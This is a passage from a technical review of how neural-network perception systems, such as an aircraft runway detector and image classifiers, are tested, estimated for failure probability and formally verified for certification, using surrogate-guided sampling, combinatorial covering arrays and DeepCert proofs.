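This takes almost no computation, since the detector does not run on any of the 250,000 points, but the real tests then affect the estimate only through the surrogate. Importance sampling with real results gives an estimate that is right on average, which is one reason Moss and colleagues give for using it. When predictions replace those results, the estimate is right on average for the surrogate's failure probability, not the detector's, and the formula does not account for the difference.

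### 571 failures in 999 tests

The evidence that the surrogate can be trusted comes from three invented problems with known answers. On one that imitates the shape of the runway detector's failure region, 999 tests chosen by the three rules gave an estimate within 0.7% of the truth. Four simpler ways of placing the tests, used with the same surrogate, were off by 26% to 58%, and plain random sampling from the operational model produced no estimate after 252,500 tests. The advantage was smaller on a problem with three smooth failure regions, where an evenly spaced grid came within 0.3% and the three rules within 0.1%.

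Moss and colleagues ran 999 tests on the runway detector in 333 rounds, and the detector failed 571 of them. They estimated its failure probability, whose true value is unknown, at 5.8 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 170. The estimate had settled after just over 400 tests.

The search targeted failures, so the fact that 57% of the tests failed does not mean the aircraft would miss the runway on most landings. The third rule draws only points where the surrogate predicts a failure, and the second tests points where a pass and a fail are about equally likely. If every test from the third rule and half of those from the second had failed, those two rules alone would have produced 500 failures. A search that was better at finding failures would have raised the rate further with the same detector. If the team had instead drawn its 999 tests from the operational model, it would have expected about 6 failures.

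The failures were also in unusual places. The most likely failure had an operational density of 0.02, compared with about 0.64 at the peak of the model. The detector seems to have worked on a normal 3-degree approach at close range.

### The same estimate from two set-ups

Durand and colleagues compare their estimate with a limit from their illustrative hazard analysis, which rates how bad it would be for an autonomous aircraft to lose each of its functions. Losing the heading is catastrophic, with a permitted probability of 10⁻⁹ per approach. Failing to detect the runway is "major", with a limit of 10⁻⁴, presumably because satellite positioning and radio landing aids also guide the aircraft. Their estimate for the detector is 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times the limit.

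That is the figure from the first paper, to both digits. The set-ups behind it are different.

| | Moss and colleagues | Durand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Angle: mean and standard deviation | 3° and 0.5° | 3° and 0.3° |
| Distance: spread of the half bell curve | 1 mile | 1.5 miles |
| Rounds | 333 | 33 |
| Tests, at three per round | 999 | 99 |
| Weight beyond 2 miles | 4.5% | 17.6% |
| Weight more than 1° from the 3° slope | 4.5% | 0.09% |
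| Estimated failure probability | 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 5.8 × 10⁻³ |

The two rows of weights, which follow from the stated distributions, show how much the choice of operational model can affect the estimate. If all the failures were beyond 2 miles and equally common there at every angle, switching from the first model to the second would raise the estimate from 0.0058 to about 0.022. If they were all at angles more than a degree off the normal slope, the same switch would lower it to about 0.00011, which almost meets the requirement. Neither extreme is likely to describe this detector, which had several separate failure regions. In some regions, the changes to the distance and angle distributions nearly cancel out. For example, the area beyond 2 miles and more than half a degree off the slope has a weight of 1.4% under one model and 1.7% under the other.

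So the agreement could be a coincidence, though a surprising one, because the number of tests differs too. The estimate in the first paper needed about 400 tests to settle, while Durand and colleagues stopped "early at only 33 iterations", after about 99 tests. Neither paper explains the match. The second may have carried the figure over from the first, misstated its settings, or tested a different version of the network that happened to give the same result.

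The second figure is not a replication of the first. Moss and colleagues warn that the estimate depends largely on the choice of operational model and that a model learned from flight data would be more realistic. Both models used here are built from round numbers. It is safest to treat 5.8 × 10⁻³ as an illustration of what the method produces, since the detector's failure probability in service could easily be several times higher or lower.

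Another problem is that the requirement is per approach, but each test is a single image. Suppose an approach yields 100 images and each has a 0.58% chance of a miss. If the misses were independent, 44% of approaches would include at least one, and almost none would consist only of misses. If the images all failed or passed together, 0.58% of approaches would fail completely. Real images from one approach resemble each other, so the true result is somewhere between these two cases, but it also depends on the aircraft's path. An aircraft coming straight in passes through every distance in turn, so if the detector fails beyond 3 miles on the normal slope, every such approach begins with misses. Whether that matters depends on the software that tracks the runway from one image to the next. Durand and colleagues calculate the probability of failure given that the aircraft is on an approach. This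 specifies when the detector is in use but does not convert a rate per image into a rate per approach.

### What to do about a missed target

Durand and colleagues say they chose a case that misses the requirement in order to show what an applicant could do next. They give three options.

The applicant can restrict the operational design domain. In the paper's example, switching the detector on only within 2 miles of the runway would bring its failure probability under 10⁻⁴. This requires nearly 99% of the failures, weighted by the paper's operational model, to occur beyond 2 miles, which is plausible because a distant runway takes up few pixels. Something else would have to guide the aircraft until it reaches that range.

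But it is hard to trust a surrogate at a level as low as 10⁻⁴. On the grid of 250,000 points, two failing cells at the most heavily weighted spot would be enough to exceed the limit. A few hundred tests can rule out a patch that small only if neighbouring points behave alike. The kernel encodes this assumption, but it is not guaranteed to hold for a neural network.

The applicant can also improve the network, using the failure map to see where it is weak. Durand and colleagues say that the people who run the certification tests should give the developers only a general description of the conditions that cause failures, not the failing images themselves, a precaution the TaxiNet team did not need for a prototype. Otherwise the developers could train the network on those images, and it would pass the test without having become better at finding runways. The TaxiNet results suggest that improving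 a network takes patience, since adding images of one known weak spot made that network worse overall.

The last option is to fly some of the test points and see whether the real detector fails where the simulated one did. This checks the estimated failure probability rather than lowering it, and it should come first because both other options rely on the failure map. Moss and colleagues suggest flying a representative subset of the points that are safe. The steep or very shallow approaches that account for some of the failures may not be safe to fly, so some of the points that most need checking may have to be left out. The self-driving car tests mentioned earlier, in which 62.5% of the simulated failures recurred on a real track, give some idea of how large the discrepancy between simulation and reality can be.

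### Does this close the certification gap?

Durand and colleagues conclude that the method produces an accurate failure probability that an applicant can link to requirements, "closing the ML certification gap". The gap exists because aviation engineers normally trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, and no one can do this for millions of trained weights. Durand and colleagues instead treat the network like hardware, which engineers qualify by measuring its performance.

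The method gives a number that developers can compare with a requirement. It works on a large modern network, built around the widely used ResNet-50, that the formal verification tools reviewed in the paper could not handle. It also works unchanged if the developers switch to another network design.

The stronger claim does not hold up, partly because of what the paper itself says. It notes that the European regulator considers a failure probability necessary but not sufficient. It says applicants should provide an exhaustive list of operating conditions and their expected proportions, as Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) had in Xwing's earlier *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*. But its own estimate uses only two conditions, "for pedagogic and plotting purposes". It gives time of day, roll angle and location as examples of further dimensions but leaves them out of the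 estimate. A condition missing from the list cannot affect the estimate, yet for TaxiNet the hour alone made the difference between failing regularly and almost always succeeding.

Moss and colleagues' definition of failure is also narrow. A detector that never missed a runway but sometimes marked a motorway as one would get a perfect score under it. Gariel and colleagues argued that no single statistic fully describes a network's performance, and they wanted separate limits on false alarms, on the accuracy of the detected position and on error rates in particular kinds of weather and light.

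Durand and colleagues set aside 3,488 real images for a certification team, and developers never see them. But the images come from nine flights, far too few to establish a failure rate as low as one in 10,000 approaches, so that rate would have to be established in simulation.

Durand and colleagues surround the network with conventional software, so the safety case does not rest entirely on the network. This software checks, for instance, whether the detected corners form a possible runway and whether the estimated position has suddenly jumped. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) likewise calls for monitoring a comparable landing system in flight, in addition to any analysis before deployment. With such checks, a rough failure probability for the detector may be enough. But the safety case then depends on how often the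 checks catch the detector's mistakes, which the paper does not estimate.

### Xwing's aircraft after 2023

Both papers say the method was then being used to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. Joby Aviation's *Joby Acquires Xwing Autonomy Division, Looks Ahead to Autonomous Flight* says that in April 2023 Xwing became the first company to receive an official FAA project designation for certifying a large uncrewed aircraft. Joby, which develops electric air taxis, bought Xwing's autonomy division in June 2024. It told FlightGlobal that the aircraft it was certifying would have a qualified pilot on board and that it was leaving autonomous aircraft to a later generation.

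The technology is still in use. In September 2026, a converted Cessna Caravan flew 3,199 miles across the United States, with stops (Ryan, 2026, *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*). It taxied, took off and landed by itself. A safety pilot on board never touched the controls, and staff on the ground supervised the flight. *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (Joby Aviation, 2026) reports that the system has completed more than 400 flights and 800 automated hours.

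That announcement reports no certificate for the autonomous system and does not mention the runway detector or a failure probability. Joby said that month, in *Joby Launches eIPP Flights in Texas* (2026), that FAA certification was in its final stage, but this appears to be for its air taxi. More than three years later, there is therefore no public sign that a regulator has accepted an estimate of this kind as evidence for a certified aircraft. The change of owner and priorities may explain this as well as any weakness in the method would.

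### Newer methods and more variables

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) is the most direct improvement on Bayesian safety validation since then, and it changes how the surrogate is used. The surrogate helps decide where to test, but the basic estimate is calculated from the real test results, each weighted by p/q. A poor surrogate therefore wastes tests and makes the estimate less certain, but does not add its own errors to it.

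Their target is the best possible q, which places every test in the failure region in proportion to p:

q*(x) = p(x) f(x) / P.

In the small grid above, q* would put 60% of the tests in the cell with weight 0.03 and 20% in each of the other two failing cells. Every failure would have a weight of exactly 0.05, so a single test would give the correct failure probability. Constructing q* requires knowing P and the failure region, so the method approaches it gradually, updating the surrogate and q after each batch of tests.

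Earlier methods often used one set of tests to train the surrogate and another to make the estimate. Renganathan and Booth object that most of the first set falls outside the failure region and contributes nothing to the estimate, so they use every test for both purposes. They also always draw some points from the operational model. Given enough tests, this guarantees that the search reaches every part of the map, whereas a similar earlier method could miss an isolated failure region if its first tests were badly placed. With only a few hundred tests, the search can still miss a small failure region.

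This method would need some adapting for the runway detector because it requires an output that shows how close a test came to failing, like the robustness score in the TaxiNet study. Moss and colleagues designed their own method for a plain pass or fail. The detector also produces a confidence score, however, and Durand and colleagues discard detections that score below 0.7, so a tester could probably use a score's distance from that threshold.

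Moss and colleagues expect that their method could include roll angle, time of day, weather and different runways, but they say that the final grid may not scale to more variables. At 500 values per variable, two variables need 250,000 points and four need 62.5 billion. The tests also become sparser. Spread evenly, 999 tests give about 32 values per variable with two variables and about 3 with six, so the surrogate has to interpolate across much wider gaps. Running more tests would narrow the gaps, but the time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests, so ten times as many tests take a thousand times as long to fit.

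Moss and colleagues already had a partial solution for systems with random outputs, which is to drop the grid and weight the real results, much as Renganathan and Booth do. Other researchers have worked on q itself. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) builds it from simple components that vary along only a few directions, so there is less to learn from each batch of tests. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with adaptive exploration to certify sets of starting conditions, which is close to what restricting the detector to 2 miles would require. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) estimates how much each of many variables contributes to the failures. A tester could use these estimates to decide which variables to keep on the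 map. All of these methods still need an operational model, which is harder to get right with six variables because it must also describe which conditions tend to occur together, such as low cloud and poor light.

An approval decision also requires the tester to state how sure they are. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) assesses whether a set of simulated landings is enough evidence that the success rate exceeds a required level. Its formula assumes that each landing's conditions are drawn independently. According to the paper, tests chosen in light of earlier results need a different formula. The 999 runway tests were chosen that way, so an applicant could not simply enter 571 failures into this formula to get a confidence level.

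## Testing several image changes together

The runway detector's map had two variables, but a vehicle's camera operates under many conditions at once. If a tester lists ten context variables with five levels each, running every combination would take 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 tests. Starting from one normal case and changing a single variable at a time takes only 41 tests, one for the normal case and four for each variable's other levels.

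Testing pairs or triples of values is a compromise between these extremes. Ten variables with five values each form 45 pairs of variables, and each pair has 25 combinations, for a total of 1,125 pairs of values. They also form 120 triples with 125 combinations each, for a total of 15,000. Each test sets all ten variables, so it covers 45 of the 1,125 pairs of values and 120 of the 15,000 triples. A tester can therefore cover every pair of values in far fewer than 1,125 tests, but needs at least 25 because any two variables have 25 combinations.

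### Failures that single changes do not reveal

In the pedestrian example, dusk and distance together caused far more misses than either did alone. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how often this happens with vision-language models, which take an image and text and reply in text. For 1,500 questions about photographs, they altered each photograph in 20 ways (five kinds of change, such as blur, at four strengths) and each question in 20 ways (such as adding typing errors). They then tested the models on all 400 combinations and the 40 single changes.

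Wan and Wang tested four models, two of them from the Qwen family. Of the questions that each Qwen model answered correctly under every change applied alone, one model got 29% wrong under at least one combination of changes, and the other got 26% wrong. In one case, a model correctly answered "Black" when the photograph was slightly blurred and when some letters in the question were replaced by similar-looking characters, but it answered "Brown" when both changes were made. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, so an average would have hidden the problem. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran those tests.

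A network can handle each of two image changes alone but fail when they are combined, even if the changes don't interact inside the network. A network's margin is the amount by which it scores the right answer above a wrong one. Suppose the margin is 3, and one change lowers it by 2 and the other by 1.5. The network still answers correctly after either change alone. Together they lower the margin to −0.5 and the network fails, although each change has the same effect as before.

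Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) made this calculation in *VLTest* for 84,768 failures in which a model handled an altered image and an altered text separately but not together. The sum of the two separate losses predicted the failure in 83.5% of these cases, and the other 16.5% were true interactions by this definition. Added losses could also explain the pedestrian results, since dusk and distance may each have reduced the margin in many scenes without causing a miss.

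Combined changes can also do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) reports this for models that take text, images and sound. It averaged the results for each pairing of a model with a type of combination, and all 16 averages showed this effect, although five could be due to chance. Part of the reason may be that another change can't lower accuracy on a question the model already gets wrong.

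### Predicting combinations from pairs

TestifAI is a tool that tests a neural network with one or two image changes at a time and predicts the results for larger combinations. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, call the method partial model tomography, after the scanning technique that reconstructs a solid object from flat images.

1. Give each change six severity levels, from 0 (absent) to 5. This makes 6³ = 216 combinations: 1 with no change, 15 with one change, 75 with two and 125 with all three.
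2. Run the 91 combinations that have at most two changes. For each one, alter the images in the test set, run the network and record which answers are right. The share of right answers is the combination's robustness score.
3. Save time by feeding in the images in batches of 100 and stopping when the score has settled, meaning that it changes by less than 0.005 between recent batches.
4. Fit a surrogate model to the recorded answers. Arif and colleagues use a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts combinations by asking questions such as "is blur above 2?".
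5. Use the surrogate to predict the other 125 scores. The tester can then ask for the average score over any region, such as all combinations with zoom above 2.

The simplest assumption that would justify such predictions is that the changes act independently. If three changes have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on their own, independence predicts 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the first two and 0.504 for all three. The tester can check the assumption on the pairs. With 1,000 images, chance typically moves a score of 0.72 by about 0.014, so a measured 0.70 would fit the prediction and 0.65 would not. A chi-squared test checks all the pairs at once by squaring each difference between the measured and predicted scores, dividing it by its expected variance, and adding up the results.

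This product rule works only for a network that is almost always right on unaltered images. One network in the study scores 0.822 on those, so three harmless changes would each score 0.822 and the rule would predict 0.56 for the combination. Dividing each score by the unaltered score before multiplying would fix this. The rule can also fail when three changes are independent in pairs but not as a triple. Arif and colleagues consider this unlikely "under realistic scenarios", but testing the changes in pairs can't confirm that.

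The random forest does not require independence, but it still relies on the pairs to show most of what happens in larger combinations, especially with the settings Arif and colleagues chose. None of the training examples contains all three changes, so a tree can't learn what a third change adds to the other two. If the trees grow to full depth, the default in the software the team used, each tree gives a combination of three changes the measured score of one of the pairs in it. For contrast 2, scale 4 and blur 2, for example, it might return the score for contrast 2 and scale 4 without blur. That prediction is too optimistic unless the blur does little further harm.

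### Savings and errors

Arif and colleagues tested five networks, four on images and one on text. They also ran all 216 combinations on each network to check the predictions.

| Test set | Network | Changes | Runs for all 216 | Runs with TestifAI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-5 | Brightness, zoom, motion blur | 2.2 million | 600,000 | 73% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | WideResNet-28-10 | Noise, brightness, JPEG compression | 2.2 million | 845,000 | 62% |
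| Driving scenes (Roboflow) | YOLOv11 | Shift, scale, contrast | 216,000 | 58,000 | 73% |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | CNN-SE | Darkening, codec errors, blur | 2.7 million | 458,000 | 83% |
| Pairs of questions (QQP) | RoBERTa | Synonyms, typos, contractions | 108,000 | 45,000 | 58% |

A run here means one input passed through the network. Leaving out the triples saves 58% of the runs in every case, and early stopping accounts for the rest of the savings.

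More than 90% of the predicted scores were within 0.1 of the true score, and for the photographs and the question pairs all of them were within 0.05. But these figures include the combinations that the team measured to train the forest. If all the larger errors fell among the 125 triples, up to 17% of the real predictions could have been off by more than 0.1. In the hardest region, the 27 triples in which every change has a severity of at least 3, the average score was off by up to 0.109, depending on the network. Predictions were worse for the digits and traffic signs, which Arif and colleagues attribute to less regular responses to combined changes.

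The main baseline was a forest trained on the same number of combinations chosen at random from the whole set. Starting with single changes and pairs gave smaller errors, both with three changes and with four (1,296 combinations). Arif and colleagues did not compare the forest with the much simpler product rule. They also chose the forest's settings using real results for triples, which a tester who had run only pairs would not have. The paper defines the error as the predicted score minus the true one but describes positive errors as underestimates, so it's unclear whether the predictions tend to be too high or too low.

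Errors of this size are acceptable for finding where a network is weak, but they are far too large for checking a requirement like the runway detector's limit of one failure in 10,000. Arif and colleagues recommend also testing some sets of three changes if the tester suspects that they combine in ways the pairs don't show.

Larger combinations can matter, but how much depends on what counts as a realistic image, since they may distort the images too much. In *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), the same team ran all 1,296 combinations of four changes on a set of small photographs. They kept the 27 combinations for which no other combination both reduced accuracy more and stayed more similar to the original images. By one measure of similarity, 6 of the 27 contained three or four changes, and by another measure 16 did.

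### Covering arrays

NIST, the US standards agency, recommends a different approach for autonomous vehicles. Its *Autonomous Systems* page argues that code coverage doesn't suit neural networks, for much the same reasons given earlier, and that testers should instead measure coverage of the input conditions. The measure is t-way coverage, the share of all possible combinations of values of any t variables that occur in at least one test. A covering array is a set of tests, preferably small, with 100% t-way coverage.

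The following array covers all pairs (t = 2) for the pedestrian classifier, with weather and clothing added as variables.

| Test | Light | Distance | Weather | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noon | 10 m | Dry | Pale |
| 2 | Noon | 40 m | Rain | Dark |
| 3 | Dusk | 10 m | Rain | Dark |
| 4 | Dusk | 40 m | Dry | Dark |
| 5 | Dusk | 40 m | Rain | Pale |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of values, so five tests cover all 24 pairs of values, whereas running every combination would take 16 tests. The saving grows quickly with more variables. However, the five tests cover only 20 of the 32 triples, and they omit what is probably the hardest case, a pedestrian in dark clothing at 40 metres in the rain at dusk.

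Real lists of conditions allow impossible combinations, such as rain from a clear sky, and the tester has to exclude these. An example in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) has 36 combinations, of which 34 are valid, and nine tests cover every valid pair.

A tester can also measure the coverage of existing tests or data. In a NIST talk, *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?*, Kuhn (2024) gives an example with four yes-or-no variables in which four tests cover 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%. The tester can then try the five missing pairs.

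Kuhn also applies the idea to training data. A network trained to recognise aircraft in 21,151 satellite images of southern California did worse on images of northern California, but a network trained on 10,849 northern images did not do worse on southern ones. Kuhn's team described the images by 12 features with three levels each. Of the pairs of values in the northern images, 12% never occurred in the southern ones, while only 2% of the pairs in the southern images never occurred in the northern ones. This difference in coverage would explain why the smaller training set worked better. But this is a single comparison, and Kuhn says the link between missing combinations and accuracy needs much more study.

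### The evidence for six factors

Covering arrays are useful only if most failures depend on a few variables. In studies from 1999 to 2004, NIST researchers counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger known software failures. In 15 years of medical device recall data, about 65% of the faults involved a single factor and 96% involved one or two, according to Kuhn. Browsers, servers and databases had more complicated faults, but none involved more than six factors. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule and concludes on its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* page that testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations can be "effectively exhaustive".

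Covering all 6-way combinations of ten variables with five levels each still takes at least 5⁶ = 15,625 tests, compared with at least 5⁴ = 625 for all 4-way combinations.

The rule describes only failures that people have found. A failure that needs eight conditions at once would seldom occur, so engineers may not have seen it. An early summary of the data, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, described the evidence as "certainly not conclusive". *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) provides a counterexample from train-control programs with deliberately inserted faults. Tests of all pairs found 52% of the faults on average, and tests of all 4-way combinations found only 60%. The tests may have missed some faults because timing matters in such programs and a list of input values leaves it out.

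### Does the rule hold for neural networks?

NIST's page on autonomous systems quotes a 2023 study by Klück and colleagues, in which tests covering all combinations of three conditions found every type of fault in automated driving systems. Random testing and guided search did not find every type in every experiment. The study tested driving systems, so it is only weak evidence of how many conditions a neural network's own errors involve.

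*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) suggests that the rule may carry over to networks, but its tests covered pairs of neurons rather than pairs of conditions such as rain. NIST counts four factors in the Tesla crash mentioned earlier: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. That is within the limit of six, but the count comes from a description of one accident. Nobody repeated the scene with each factor removed to see whether all four were necessary.

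The theoretical case against the rule seems stronger to me than these examples do.

Conventional programs fail at particular branches, and each branch usually depends on only a few variables. A network has no such branches separating one image condition from another. Haze, dusk and distance all affect the same pixels, and each can reduce the margin. NIST gave up code coverage because a network's behaviour does not come from explicit logic. That is also a reason to doubt that a rule learned from conventional programs applies to networks.

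Suppose each of ten conditions removes 0.12 from a margin of 1 when it is at its worst level. The network then fails only when at least nine conditions are at their worst together. A 6-way covering array guarantees a test with any given six at their worst, but those six remove only 0.72, so the network could pass every test in the array. A tester who can read the margin could predict the failure from ten tests that each change one condition. Methods that predict untested combinations therefore suit effects that add up better than covering arrays do, and most of the failures that Duan and colleagues analysed came from such effects.

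An array can also miss a fault by chance. A fault in ordinary code usually appears every time its conditions hold, but the invented pedestrian classifier missed only 31 of 100 pedestrians at dusk and 40 metres. The five-test array includes that pair of conditions twice. If each test used one scene, and weather and clothing made no difference, both tests would pass 48% of the time. Each row of an array therefore needs many scenes.

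The choice of levels also affects which failures a test finds. A tester who started the TaxiNet aircraft at 0, 600, 1,200 and 1,800 m would have covered all those values but missed the failures around 1,450 m. Proofs over a continuous range, described in the next section, can cover the values between levels for a single change, but neither they nor an array can cover a condition that nobody listed.

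Wan and Wang provide the most direct test, because they had already run all 400 combinations and could check what a smaller set would have found. They built arrays of 25 tests that covered every pair of values for any two of four factors: the kind and strength of the image change, and the kind and strength of the text change. For the two Qwen models, the table shows how many of the questions with a hidden failure each choice of 25 tests exposed.

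| How the 25 combinations were chosen | Questions with a hidden failure that the tests exposed |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| Covering array for pairs | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that most often broke the other models | About 80% |

The arrays did better than random choice but missed more than 40% of the vulnerable questions. This doesn't refute the six-factor rule, since there were only four factors and covering all four would have meant running all 400 combinations. The number of factors also depends on how the tester defines them. A blurred photograph with a mistyped question is two factors if each altered input counts as one, and four if the kind and strength of each alteration count separately. But for these models, covering every pair was not enough, and records of other models' failures were a better guide to what to test.

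## Proving that a classifier withstands haze, contrast change and blur

A classifier that labels an image correctly at 25% and 50% haze may still mislabel it at 40%. Formal verification can cover the untested levels by proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses both testing and proof to find how much haze, contrast change or blur an image can take before a classifier mislabels it.

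The researchers used two sets of 32-by-32-pixel colour images and built six networks for each. One set shows German speed-limit signs in seven classes, from 30 to 120 km/h. The other is CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include trucks, automobiles and birds.

### One number for the strength of a change

Each change has a strength ε between 0 and 1. In work on adversarial examples, ε instead limits the change to each pixel. The formulas apply to colour values x from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright).

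Haze mixes every pixel with a fog colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC.

At ε = 1 only the fog colour is left. The contrast formula pushes values away from the middle value of 0.5 and cuts off anything that leaves the range from 0 to 1:

x′ = max(0, min(1, (x − 0.5ε) / (1 − ε))).

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

x′ᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ αₖₗ xᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ.

The weights α add up to 1 and follow a two-dimensional bell curve, which gets wider as ε increases.

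The team released its code as a toolset called Contextual Robustness. In the file *Source code for contextual_robustness.transforms*, the haze is white and the blur averages over a square of 17 by 17 pixels. The table applies these settings to two neighbouring pixels on either side of a sharp vertical edge between a dark area (0.2) and a bright area (0.9).

| Change | Dark pixel, ε = 0.2 | Dark pixel, ε = 0.5 | Bright pixel, ε = 0.2 | Bright pixel, ε = 0.5 |
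|---|---|---|---|---|
| White haze | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Contrast | 0.13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blur | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The two pixels start 0.7 apart. At ε = 0.5, haze halves this difference, the contrast formula increases it to the maximum of 1, and blur reduces it to about 0.31. Haze reduces differences across the whole image, whereas blur mainly affects edges and fine detail.

The same ε does not mean the same severity for different changes, and the blur scale is especially hard to interpret. Paterson and colleagues describe ε as proportional to the width of the bell curve, but in the released code the curve's standard deviation is 0.43 pixels at ε = 0, 0.85 at 0.5 and 4.2 at 0.9. Some blur therefore remains even at ε = 0, where the dark pixel in the example already has a value of 0.28. Readers need the formula to interpret a claim that a network withstands blur up to ε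 = 0.5.

### Searching for the smallest harmful ε

For each image and network, DeepCert looks for the smallest ε that changes the classification. If the network labels the unaltered image correctly, the search tries ε = 0.5. It then continues in the upper half of the range if the network is still correct, and in the lower half if it is wrong. It keeps halving the range until it is narrower than 0.002, which takes nine steps. DeepCert also saves the altered image that the network got wrong, so an engineer can judge whether the system would ever meet haze that thick.

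When each step is a single test, the search relies on the assumption that a network that answers correctly at 0.25 also does so at every lower value, without testing those values.

When each step is a proof, the search checks the whole range from 0 to ε, so it doesn't need the assumption. If the range from 0 to 0.5 contains no error, neither does any shorter range starting at 0. An error between 0 and 0.25 is also in every longer range starting at 0.

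### What the verifier does

Paterson and colleagues ran the proofs with Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks, and extended it to handle haze. For one image and one upper limit p, Marabou receives four constraints:

1. The scores y are the network's output for the altered image, y = f(x′). This constraint contains all the network's weights.
2. The strength ε is between 0 and p.
3. Every pixel of the altered image follows the haze formula, with the original image and the fog colour as fixed numbers.
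4. Some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one.

Marabou then looks for values that satisfy all four constraints. If it finds some, it returns them, including the altered image that the network gets wrong. If it reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable, it has proved that no ε between 0 and p causes an error. It can also run out of time without an answer. The released code, *Source code for contextual_robustness.formal*, runs a separate query for each wrong class. A speed sign has six wrong classes, so nine steps of the search can take up to 54 queries.

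Most neurons in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. As long as no ReLU switches between the two, a network's output changes linearly as ε increases, which is why Marabou can check infinitely many values of ε at once.

This example uses an invented network with one pixel and two neurons. The pixel's value is 0.2, so white haze of strength ε changes it to x′ = 0.2 + 0.8ε. The neurons are A = max(0, x′ − 0.4) and B = max(0, x′ − 0.6), and the margin of the right class over the wrong one is 0.1 − A + 2B.

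| Range of ε | Active neurons | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | None | 0.1 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | A | 0.3 − 0.8ε |
| 0.5 to 1 | A and B | 0.8ε − 0.5 |

A tester who tried ε = 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 would find a positive margin every time, but the network is wrong between 0.375 and 0.625. A verifier instead checks the margin at both ends of each of the three rows. The margin follows a straight line within each row, so its lowest value there is always at one end. For a limit of p = 0.3, for example, the margin never falls below 0.06, which proves that the network is right throughout that range.

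A real network has far more neurons, and n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states. Marabou rules out many of these combinations by calculating limits on each neuron's input, but enough can remain to make proofs very slow.

### How closely testing and proof agreed

Paterson and colleagues compared testing with proof for haze on two of the speed-sign networks, using the first 30 images of 70 km/h signs that the networks labelled correctly. Both methods gave the same smallest ε for all 30 images. The results for 30 CIFAR-10 images were similar, with one exception.

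The exception was an image of a truck. Testing gave a smallest harmful ε of 0.365, and Marabou gave 0.0723, about a fifth of that. As the haze thickened, the network classified the truck as an automobile from ε = 0.0723 to at least 0.15, as a truck again at 0.18 and 0.2, and as a bird at 0.365. The testing search must have found an error at 0.5 and a correct answer at 0.25, after which it tested no values below 0.25. The search with Marabou found that the range from 0 to 0.25 contained an error, so it continued within that range. It ended with a proof that the network classifies the image correctly for every ε up to 0.070.

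Paterson and colleagues correctly conclude that guarantees require formal verification, but testing more values of ε would also have found this error. The band of wrong answers was at least 0.07 wide, so several of 100 evenly spaced values would have fallen inside it, and testing them would have meant running a small network 100 times. A proof also rules out bands too narrow for any such sweep to hit.

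The proofs covered only the least accurate networks.

| Networks (two of each kind per image set) | Accuracy on speed signs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Methods used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ReLU only | 81.6% and 84.7% | 49.1% and 47.5% | Testing and proof |
| Large, ReLU only | 86.8% and 86.6% | 53.2% and 53.0% | Testing |
| Convolutional | 98.8% and 98.4% | 84.1% and 85.2% | Testing |

Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images at the time, apply the same small filters across the whole picture. They were the only networks in the study accurate enough to consider using, but Paterson and colleagues report no proofs about them. Paterson and colleagues also give no neuron counts or running times. The toolset's guide says that the formal method "takes significantly longer" than testing and recommends running it on a subset of the images. Its *Examples* test every network on all the test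 images but verify only the small networks, on 35 speed signs and 50 CIFAR-10 images.

### No network was best under every condition

The tests covered every network and all three changes, and they are more useful than the proofs for choosing a network. On unaltered speed signs, the convolutional network with 98.8% accuracy was slightly ahead of the other convolutional network. It stayed ahead in haze up to an ε of about 0.7, but the other network did better beyond that and under the contrast change. Among the large ReLU networks, the one with 86.8% accuracy lost its lead with even a little haze, while a network with nearly the same accuracy did well in haze but poorly under the contrast change. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks did much better than the others under most conditions but fell behind the simpler ones when blur exceeded 0.7.

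Paterson and colleagues suggest that a vehicle with a haze sensor could switch between networks. The sensor would need to report something close to ε, which is a number in a formula rather than a measurement of visibility.

The convolutional networks seemed almost immune to haze on 50 km/h signs because they label a solid white image as 50 km/h. At ε = 1 the haze hides the sign completely, so the label is correct only by accident. Reading a 50 km/h limit from blank fog would be a fault in a car, but in this test it raises the robustness score.

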